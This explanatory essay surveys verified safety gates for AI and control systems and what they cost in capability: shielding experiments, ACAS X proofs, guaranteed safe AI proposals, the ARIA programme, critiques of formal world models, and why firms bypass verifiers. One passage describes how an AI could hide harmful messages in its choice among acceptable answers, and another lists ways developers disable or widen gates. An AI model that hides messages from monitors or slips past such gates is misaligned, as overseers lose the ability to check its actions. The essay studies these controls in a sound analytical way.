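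Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such a gate can prevent nearly all crashes while keeping traffic moving, because it brakes gently and only when the gap is unsafe. By contrast, lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h slows everybody and lengthens travel times by about two-thirds. They estimate that accidents would fall by at least 99 per cent, assuming that all road users comply with the rules and that sensors and hardware fail in fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous situations. This estimate is not a trial result.

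### Experiments with and without a gate

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to correct a learning agent. Replacing swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random in this study. Projecting changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as a barrier function does. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. All three used the same verified set of safe states, so differences between them do not come from different models.

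The main task was to keep a simulated drone hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone moved in a vertical plane, which gave it six state variables. Krasowski and colleagues trained each combination of gate and learning algorithm ten times. Rewards closer to zero are better, and no gated agent ever violated the specification. The table shows three of the five algorithms, two of which are versions of the same one, PPO:

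| Algorithm | Violation rate, no gate | Reward, no gate | Reward, replacing | Reward, projecting | Reward, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

The gate greatly improved the first two agents, which had ended up almost permanently outside the safe set without it. This task favours a gate because the safe set surrounds the point where the drone should hover, so keeping the drone safe also keeps it near its target. The last row better shows how much capability a gate removes, since that agent was already safe without one. Masking and projection made it clearly worse, while replacement made almost no difference. When Krasowski and colleagues also penalised the agent during training for each rejected action, replacement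 matched the ungated score of −0.11, and the gate almost never intervened.

The gate's intervention rate varied far more than the rewards. With a fourth algorithm, SAC, the gate changed 5 per cent of actions under replacement and 52 per cent under projection, while the rewards were −0.15 and −0.20 respectively. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection often moves the machine to the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step. Replacement with a random safe action is a larger correction, but it may leave more safe actions available afterwards. Making the smallest correction to each command therefore does not always minimise the loss over a whole task.

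The second benchmark shows how much a gate can cost when the task and the safe set don't coincide. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, built a Simplex-style gate that learns the machine's dynamics from experience. It lets the agent act only if the backup could, with high probability, bring the machine back to a verified set within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee is therefore a probability. One of the methods they compared it with, PPO-Lag, has no gate and only trains the agent to respect the limits on average. Higher returns are better:

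| Task | Return with the gate | Return with PPO-Lag | Probability that PPO-Lag stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while the cart moves at a set speed | 30.7 | 171.0 | 81.1% |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 91.3 | 73.2 | 88.4% |
| Steer around a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 34.2 | 0% |
| Drive along a road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.9 | 0% |

By the end of training, the gate kept the machine safe in every run, and on the road task it did not reduce reward. On the moving-cart task, the gated agent earned less than a fifth of PPO-Lag's reward, but the pole fell in about one in five PPO-Lag runs. Some of that loss may come from the gate rather than the safety rule, since DMPS, a gate that knows the exact dynamics, averaged 65.1 on the same task and was also always safe. However, DMPS was tested on an easier version without noise or disturbances, and both averages come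 from only five runs with large variation.

### Does a gate help agents learn?

Several of these experiments found that agents learn faster with a gate, because they waste less time on actions that end in a crash. But when Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe learning, they found comparisons that favoured the new methods, for example by giving them easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this.

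They then trained 880 agents of their own on a pendulum and two spacecraft-docking tasks, with ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested the agents with the gate on and off. Some agents had come to depend on the gate. In one set of two-dimensional docking runs, agents trained with a Simplex gate docked successfully 92 per cent of the time with it on and 34 per cent with it off. In three dimensions, penalising agents for each intervention during training prevented this dependence: they succeeded 89 per cent of the time with the gate on and 92 per cent with it off. The same penalty helped much less in two dimensions.

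Hamilton and colleagues judged training methods mainly by how well the agents did without a gate. By that standard, the best method was to train without one and penalise violations. Dependence on the gate is less of a problem for a machine that will always run behind it, but developers who train a machine with a gate can't assume that the machine will still work if the gate fails.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from the gate. Its controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Without the gate, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a drone. But the experiment also removed the penalty for triggering the gate, so the penalty may account for part of the difference.

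### Machines with many moving parts

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the most precise method for finding the safe set, computes whether the machine can stay safe from each point on a grid. With 100 values per variable, the grid for a drone moving in a plane, which has six state variables, needs a trillion points. A drone moving in three dimensions has twelve variables and would need a trillion trillion points. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit for grid methods at about six variables on standard hardware.

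Engineers can get past this limit by accepting a smaller safe set or a weaker guarantee. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a barrier function is easier to obtain than the full safe set but generally covers only part of it. Once engineers have either one, checking a command takes little computation. Krasowski and colleagues note that other methods that track whole sets of reachable states scale much better but cannot represent safe sets of every shape. Neural networks can approximate the safe set for machines with many variables, but the result has no formal guarantee, according to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*.

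A gate can also test a command by simulating it many times, but strict safety levels make this slow. Goodall and Belardinelli quote a formula that gives about 460,000 simulations per command for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step and 99 per cent confidence (they print 46,000, apparently a slip). Their own gate calculates the uncertainty without sampling, but they expect even this to become demanding above about 20 variables.

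They also tried the gate on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables that earns points for staying upright and for hopping forward. The gated robot never fell and scored 1,000, almost the same as the 1,005 of an ungated method that was safe 97.6 per cent of the time. But the verified set was so small that the gate replaced every one of the agent's actions with the backup's. All 1,000 points were the bonus for staying upright through 1,000 steps, and the robot earned nothing for hopping. Like the agent that does nothing on customer-service tasks, it scored well despite having lost the ability the task was meant to measure.

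### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, is one of the best-studied cases outside the laboratory. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. It is designed to keep two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Unlike the other gates in this section, it advises the pilot and doesn't block commands.

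The system chooses its advice from a large table of scores, which its designers computed by optimisation. Near-collisions get large negative scores and advisories get small negative ones, so the table already penalises disturbing the pilot. Most of the time, the best-scoring choice is to issue no advisory.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain why nobody has directly verified the table. It defines 29,212,664 regions, which would lead to at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead proved which advisories are safe in which situations. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates an early version of the theorem:

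(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L means that the current advisory will remain safe even if the system issues no new one. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test ?L, or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then accelerates and both aircraft move. The star stands for any number of rounds, and the brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the flight starts in a safe situation, no collision ever occurs.

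The theorem applies to a mathematical model in which every advisory passes the test. It does not establish that the real table issues only such advisories, so confidence in the complete system also requires testing. The early proofs also assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues dropped that assumption for several models and gave computer-checked proofs that the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision. They had to assume limits on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft.

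All these results depend on how the pilot responds. The ACAS X specification allows the pilot 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory and assumes the aircraft then accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. After the 5-second delay, the aircraft takes about 3 seconds to reach that climb rate, gaining 39 feet, and another 2.4 seconds to gain a total of 100 feet. The warning therefore has to come about 10.6 seconds before the aircraft meet. If the designers assumed a 10-second delay, it would have to come 5 seconds earlier, and pilots would get more warnings about aircraft that would have turned away in time.

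These margins don't help if the pilot does the opposite of what the system advises. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, even though the predecessor of ACAS X had given both crews correct instructions. One crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the system's instruction to climb.

### Sensors, other people and wrong models

Everything so far assumes that the gate has accurate positions for the machine and its surroundings. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if observations are correct within known error bounds, so engineers have to verify the perception system too. If the errors are small, the machine loses only some performance. For example, if a car's distance sensor can be wrong by 3 metres, the car can keep 38 metres clear instead of 35. But extra margin doesn't help if the camera fails to detect a pedestrian.

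The original Simplex design doesn't address this problem, because it supervises the controller but assumes the sensor data is correct. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends it to perception by having a learned perception system work with a safety-oriented one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is still infeasible, and recommends run-time gates to cover part of the remaining risk.

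Other people are harder to model than machinery. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives an example in which the proof assumes that no comet will hit the car in front and bring it to a sudden stop. Ruling out such events allowed the 10-metre gap in the braking example. Krasowski and colleagues add that engineers often weaken the specification so that unavoidable accidents caused by others don't count as violations. A car under such a rule can drive at normal speeds, while one that had to avoid every possible collision might never leave the side of the road. Cars therefore lose little capability partly because the guarantee covers fewer accidents.

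The fallback can be dangerous for the same reason. Braking hard is safe in a model with one obstacle ahead, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that it can cause a crash with the car behind. Their gate brakes earlier and more gently, so it also intervenes in situations that would have resolved without it.

Finally, the physical model can be wrong. Suppose the car's engineers assumed the brakes would always deliver at least 8 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The gate permits 20 m/s with 35 metres of clear road. If there is an obstacle at the end of that distance, the car travels 10 metres before it starts braking, brakes for the remaining 25, and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h), even though every calculation was valid under the model. Assuming 4 m/s² at all times would prevent this crash but reduce speed and capacity by the amounts worked out above.

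A gate that detects which conditions apply can avoid much of that cost. If the gate could reliably tell a wet road from a dry one, the car would need 60 metres only on wet roads. Krasowski and colleagues describe a similar approach by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer, whose gate for adaptive cruise control compares the car's recent motion with several candidate models. The guarantee holds as long as at least one of the models is correct at all times. Gates that learn the model from scratch need less prior knowledge, but they are least reliable at the start. Goodall and Belardinelli's gate allowed some violations early in training, before its model of the machine was accurate.

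## Is the approach practical outside narrow domains?

Gates have reduced usefulness least in narrow jobs, such as airline customer service or keeping a drone in place, where people could write down both the rules and the facts that matter. Two groups of researchers want far more general AI systems to come with proofs of safety. Neither has measured how much usefulness those systems would lose, and the largest programme to test the idea has turned to verifying software instead. Critics say the general version is far beyond current science. The most convincing replies accept tighter restrictions on the AI, which makes the approach more feasible but the AI less useful.

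### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems in dangerous roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. It also argues that testing alone cannot show that a system meets them, because testers can miss serious failures. The paper compares AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

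In the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier may give, instead of a strict proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computing time. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

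Some of their examples are bounded, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or an AI chip that works only in a permitted area. Others are open-ended, such as a household robot that lets no harm come to people, or a "climate agent" that stabilises the climate. For these, they list what the specification and the model would have to cover but construct neither. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built the more ambitious systems.

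Many open-ended specifications need a definition of harm, and the paper offers a starting point. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility d, which represents what is normal. An action with outcome o causes harm if an alternative action would have led to an outcome o′ such that:

u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′)

Suppose an agent books the last room in a hotel, which leaves another family with a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.9. The booking is harmful if the default utility is 0.5 but not if it is 0.3, so the choice of default determines whether the gate blocks the booking. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying this definition of harm in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

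In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make stronger claims. They too begin with bounded problems, such as secure logins, blockchains and privacy protocols, but they also want general AI systems that provably never lie, escape or invent bioweapons. They call proof the only path to guaranteed control.

The approach has two proposed designs. In one, an AI system must prove that its recommended actions are safe before anyone acts on them, even if nobody understands the system. In the other, neural networks discover knowledge, AI tools turn that knowledge into ordinary programs with proofs, and developers deploy only the programs.

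"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" uses Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that proof is the only path. By that theorem, any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from them. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find that way. This argument shows that a proof exists whenever a finite system is safe under its formal model, but not that anybody can find the proof in a useful time or that the formal model is right.

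### What the proposals say about cost

Neither paper claims that the burden of guaranteeing safety will be small. Dalrymple and colleagues say the approach could plausibly work "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". They warn that a high "safety tax" gives developers a reason to skip a safety measure, and that guarantees for even fairly simple properties of software currently impose "a very high burden". They hope to spread this burden across systems, and expect that once good specifications and scalable methods exist, developers could verify new systems "at a much lower marginal cost".

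If the shared specifications and tools cost F and verifying each system costs m, the average cost over N systems is:

F/N + m

If F is £10 million and m is £100,000, both invented figures, a single system costs £10.1 million, but 100 systems cost £200,000 each. Building more systems therefore lowers what Leike calls the development tax on each one, but not the performance tax. If a specification blocks 5 per cent of harmless actions, it blocks the same share in the hundredth system as in the first unless somebody improves it.

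Tegmark and Omohundro say that provably safe infrastructure is worth "a fair amount of inconvenience and possibly large amounts of expense". They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. For comparison, the world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023.

They are more optimistic about performance, and write that "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit". Their reason is that neural networks are exceptionally good at learning, but a trained network is only one of many efficient ways to run a computation. This prediction is about replacing neural networks with verified programs that replicate what the networks do, so equal performance is largely assumed. It doesn't cover an agent that keeps its neural network and must have each action checked before taking it.

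### The ARIA programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme that tests these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, was the programme's first director, and Nora Ammann, a co-author, succeeded him.

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the second thesis of ARIA's programme, summarises the first, published in early 2024. ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped that success would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind gates. The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use those tools, and applications.

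ARIA dropped the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and ARIA would more likely than not have selected nobody. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools.

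In 2026, ARIA made a second change that matters more for capability cost. It cancelled its planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. The applications part was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. ARIA explained that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gates has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

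Neither reason is evidence of how much capability a gate removes. The first-round projects are continuing, but the cancelled round was the part of the programme most likely to show how useful a gated AI system remains in a physical setting.

Under the second thesis, fleets of AI agents would produce software, hardware designs and control systems that come with proofs. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids, which now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires. Ammann describes future controllers with certificates for both safety and performance. Such controllers could show how much performance remains under a guarantee, but the thesis reports no such result yet.

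### What engineers have demonstrated

The best precedent is HACMS, a project of the US military research agency DARPA that predates the programme. In HACMS, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann notes that verification has historically scaled poorly to larger systems, and that AI could change this.

One of ARIA's first-round teams, SAILS, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses for AI with guarantees. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test such systems. Even with better theorem provers, somebody would still have to do work like these interviews to learn how a supply chain operates before anyone could prove things about it.

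In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported rapid progress in verifying software. The share of existing programs that AI could prove correct rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. In a harder test, people wrote only the specification, and AI had to write the program and the proof. It succeeded in 82 per cent of cases with Dafny, 44 per cent with Rust and 27 per cent with Lean. Tegmark's group is also verifying the messaging app Signal.

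If a gate ran only programs with such proofs, an agent with the success rate for Lean would have nothing to run in 73 of 100 tasks. The loss of capability would be smaller, because the AI would also get some programs wrong if it didn't have to prove them. The talk gives no success rate for unproved programs, so the loss can't be calculated from it. The figures are also a year old. Most of the set-ups Lwin tested in 2026 solved at least 93 of 100 Lean tasks, though those tasks asked for proofs, not new programs.

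These projects show that engineers can verify important software and that AI makes verification easier. None reports how much work the same agent completes with and without a gate.

### Incomplete models of the world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs about the physical world are only as reliable as the models and data behind them. Ammann quotes and answers this criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson adds that such a proof would need detailed data about the starting conditions.

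Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a gate can use the prediction without the exact temperature or every detail of the starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly, by proving safety for a whole set of things people might do.

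This reply makes a guarantee easier to obtain, but it can also reduce capability. In an invented example, an agent heats a tank that starts at 20 degrees and must not exceed 60. If the agent plans a rise of q degrees, the model guarantees only that the actual rise will be at most q + e. The gate therefore requires:

20 + q + e ≤ 60, which means q ≤ 40 − e

With an error margin of 5 degrees, the agent can plan a rise of up to 35 degrees. With a margin of 20, it can plan a rise of only 20. With a margin of 40, the model is sound, but the agent can't heat the tank at all.

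Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular tool for testing software, thinks this would happen in practice. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be informative enough to use. The drone and car experiments described earlier show that sound models can be informative enough for some machines, but it is unclear how far this extends beyond such machines.

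In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of proposed projects, Steve Omohundro uses a simple calculation to show how bounds can become too wide. If x is any number between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as unrelated can only bound the result between −1 and 1. Splitting the range into ten pieces narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1, but with ten variables each split this way, there are 10 billion combinations to check. Cleverer methods keep track of how the variables are related.

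Another participant objected that the bounds would still be far too wide for a large language model. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Omohundro replies that a gate doesn't need to bound the model's behaviour, only the action or short program that the model proposes. That answers the objection about neural networks, but it doesn't help when the complicated system is what the agent acts on, such as a patient's body or a city's traffic.

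Ammann also points out that simple models can be good enough for difficult tasks. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody had certified how large the simulation's errors could be, so the robot is not evidence that a simple model can support a guarantee.

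Model errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy satisfies the specification under that model for n steps, it satisfies it in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the chance of a safety failure at each step, is 0.001, the chance of no failure is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann replies that short periods may be enough, because a Simplex design only requires showing that the backup controller could still recover after the next few steps. That works for a robot that can stop safely, but less well for an agent that sends emails, because the backup controller can't undo an email that has been sent.

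A monitor can also compare observations with the model and switch to the backup if they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Checking the model makes sense because the guarantee depends on it, but that dependence also means that a "provably safe" action is less certain to be safe in the real world than the term suggests.

Some people who are very worried about advanced AI share the critics' doubts. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the world works. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this type of objection by arguing that every safety strategy depends on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. People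 can then criticise the assumptions, which may still be false.

### DNA synthesis

The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds says that Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, and that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and predicting a sequence's effects exactly would require quantum chemistry.

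Omohundro replies that the paper never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list approved sequences, and the gate would stop the machine from producing any others. This is much easier to prove, but the paper's wording partly supports Hatfield-Dodds, since it says that "biochemical design AI would not synthesize designs unless they were provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Elsewhere they make the more modest suggestion of a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

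These are three different specifications, and they have very different costs:

| What the machine must prove | Feasible now? | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is safe for humans | No | Almost everything, because nobody can supply the proofs |
| The sequence is on an approved list | Yes | Every new sequence until the board approves it |
| The sequence is not a listed pathogen | Yes, if the list defines what counts as a match | Little, but unknown dangers get through |

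There are about 10⁶⁰ (4¹⁰⁰) possible sequences of 100 bases, so a list can include only a tiny fraction of them. The restriction would hardly affect a laboratory that keeps ordering the same few sequences, but one that designs new proteins could lose most of its work or spend a lot of time waiting for approval. Hatfield-Dodds poses a similar challenge for a whole biology laboratory, which is to write a specification that blocks unsafe outcomes but not the research of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. Omohundro's reply therefore largely settles whether such a gate is feasible, but it leaves open how much research the gate would prevent.

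Someone also has to verify that the proof describes the actual machine and not a modified copy. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. Ammann's thesis still lists establishing this kind of trust as an open challenge, especially when a proof passes between organisations.

### Open-ended work

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that verified programs wouldn't be a competitive replacement for general AI, because ordinary software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Tegmark conjectures that the share of a neural network's knowledge that AI can turn into code grows with intelligence. People, for example, can write some of what they know as programs, and cats can't. He presents no test of this conjecture. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that a system might need general human-level intelligence to turn all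 its own knowledge into code, by which point it could be too late to help with safety.

A gate avoids this problem because the neural network can keep working behind it. But Omohundro wants the gate to be strict, and says an AI that cannot prove that its proposal meets the safety requirements "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A commenter on the project list replied that this would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use, even after a massive effort to improve verification. Neither Omohundro nor the commenter gives a measurement of how much capability the requirement would sacrifice.

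Ammann discusses an even tighter restriction, in which the gate requires a proof that the answer is both correct and unique. If a task has many acceptable answers, a clever AI could hide a harmful message in its choice among them. A choice among k acceptable answers can convey log₂ k bits, so choosing one of 1,024 holiday plans can convey 10 bits. Under the uniqueness requirement, the AI could only give the one provable answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

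Some mathematical problems have a unique answer, but requests to plan a holiday, write a letter or draft a business plan usually have many acceptable ones. Ammann therefore suggests that the gate could limit how much information the AI's choice of answer conveys, instead of requiring a unique answer. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify if the gate required both soundness and uniqueness. An estimate of that fraction would be more informative about the capability cost than anything else in the debate, but Ammann's argument for uniqueness doesn't include one.

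Ammann says that the approach suits some threats and not others, and that it is worth serious investment but not certain to succeed. Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair to the extent that success with logins and firewalls is only weak evidence that the approach would work for household robots or medical agents.

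### What cheaper proofs have changed

Proponents have mostly been right that AI would make proofs cheap. Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote in 2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years. By November 2026, AI had helped produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier, and proofs about software often cost less than a dollar. Omohundro argues that programmers won't need to learn formal verification because they can ask an AI to do it. The "very high burden" of 2024 is now much lower where a good specification and model already exist.

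Making proofs easier to produce has done less to settle the disagreements about models and specifications. According to Ammann's thesis, as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully. AI can look for gaps in them, but a theorem prover cannot discover what an unfamiliar DNA sequence does in the body. It is still unclear whether anybody can model such things well enough. A faster prover also can't help the agent with the water tank. If the error margin is 20 degrees, the agent still can't plan a rise of more than 20, and only a better model would reduce that loss of capability.

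Omohundro's other main reply, which also answers the impossibility theorems, is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. For example, a lock could physically separate the part that senses the shape of the key from the part that checks it. A thief who can reach only the first part would learn nothing about the correct key. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose a provably unpickable mechanical lock as one of their projects.

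Hatfield-Dodds saw the lock as a compact test of the whole approach and bet Ben Goldhaber $10,000 to $1,000 that it wouldn't succeed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified design and made at least three copies of it. If the locks exist by then, Goldhaber wins if experts make credible attempts to pick them by the end of 2027 and fail. At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even with about a 9 per cent chance of winning. Goldhaber later put the chance below 10 per cent, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months. If nobody builds the lock, however, the reason may be a lack of interest rather than impossibility.

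## Will competition push developers and users to bypass the verifier?

Cheaper proofs reduce what a gate costs, but as long as it costs anything, somebody can save time or money by going around it. This rarely takes technical skill, because the people who pay for a gate usually control its settings too. Bypass is therefore mostly a business decision, and it takes four main forms:

- switching the gate off, for one session or permanently
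- widening the rules until they permit nearly everything
- letting an action through when the search for a proof runs out of time
- approving requests without reading them, where the fallback is to ask a person

Unless somebody switches the gate off completely, it keeps running and its verifier may still be sound. A supplier can then truthfully tell customers that its agent has a gate, even if the gate rarely stops anything.

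### A break-even example

A hypothetical firm earns $10 for each task its agent completes. Adding a gate lowers the agent's completion rate from 70 to 60 per cent, which costs the firm $1.00 in revenue per attempted task. The extra computing costs another $0.50, bringing the total to $1.50 per attempted task.

Without the gate, the agent causes $10,000 of harm once in every 5,000 tasks, or $2.00 per task on average. If the gate prevents all of that harm, it is worth having, because it saves $0.50 more than it costs. But part of the harm may fall on customers or strangers. If the firm bears a share s of it, the firm gains by bypassing the gate when:

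2.00 × s < 1.50, which means s < 0.75

In general, the break-even share is the cost of the gate divided by the harm it prevents:

| Completions lost per 100 tasks | Cost of the gate per task | Harm prevented per task | The firm gains by bypassing if it bears less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.50 | $2.00 | 75% |
| 5 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 50% |
| 0 | $0.50 | $2.00 | 25% |
| 10, and the gate prevents only 80% of the harm | $1.50 | $1.60 | 94% |
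| 20 | $2.50 | $2.00 | Bypassing always pays |

In the last row, the firm would be right to bypass the gate, because the gate costs more than the harm it prevents.

Liability determines s, the share of the harm that the firm pays for. If the firm must pay for all the harm that victims can trace to it, but they can trace only 60 per cent, then s is 0.6 and the firm bypasses the gate. Courts could correct this by awarding 1.25 times the harm in each traced case, which raises s to 0.75. That wouldn't work for a firm with only $5,000, because it can't pay for more than half of a $10,000 accident.

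Insurance can make the problem worse. If the firm's premium is the same with or without a gate, and the firm pays only the first $1,000 of each accident, it bears just $0.20 per ungated task on average. A discount for gated agents gives the firm a reason to keep the gate if it exceeds $1.30 per task. The insurer can afford a discount of up to $1.80, the amount it would otherwise expect to pay out, but it has to know that the gate stayed on.

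Competition doesn't change the 75 per cent figure, but it puts a firm that keeps its gate on principle at a disadvantage. If every firm bears 20 per cent of the harm, an ungated rival saves $1.10 per task and can cut its prices.

A year without accidents can also mislead a firm. A firm that runs 1,000 ungated tasks a year has about an 82 per cent chance of having no accident that year. If it has none, it will have saved $1,500, and its managers may conclude that the gate was unnecessary.

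### Racing to be first

In the break-even example, the firm's best choice doesn't depend on whether its rivals use a gate. The developers of the most advanced AI may be in a different position, with a large prize for finishing first and a possible disaster that hurts everybody. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled such a race:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
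- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

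A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

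s × e/μ = 1/n, which means s = μ/(en)

If the calculated value of s is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions.

The model also gives a reason to reduce how much safety slows teams down. In the model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by half a unit, a team's score would be c − s/2, which ranks the teams in the same order as 2c − s. Halving the slowdown therefore has the same effect as doubling μ. In the example with two teams and e = 1, it cuts the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero, although the teams are as hostile as before.

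Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

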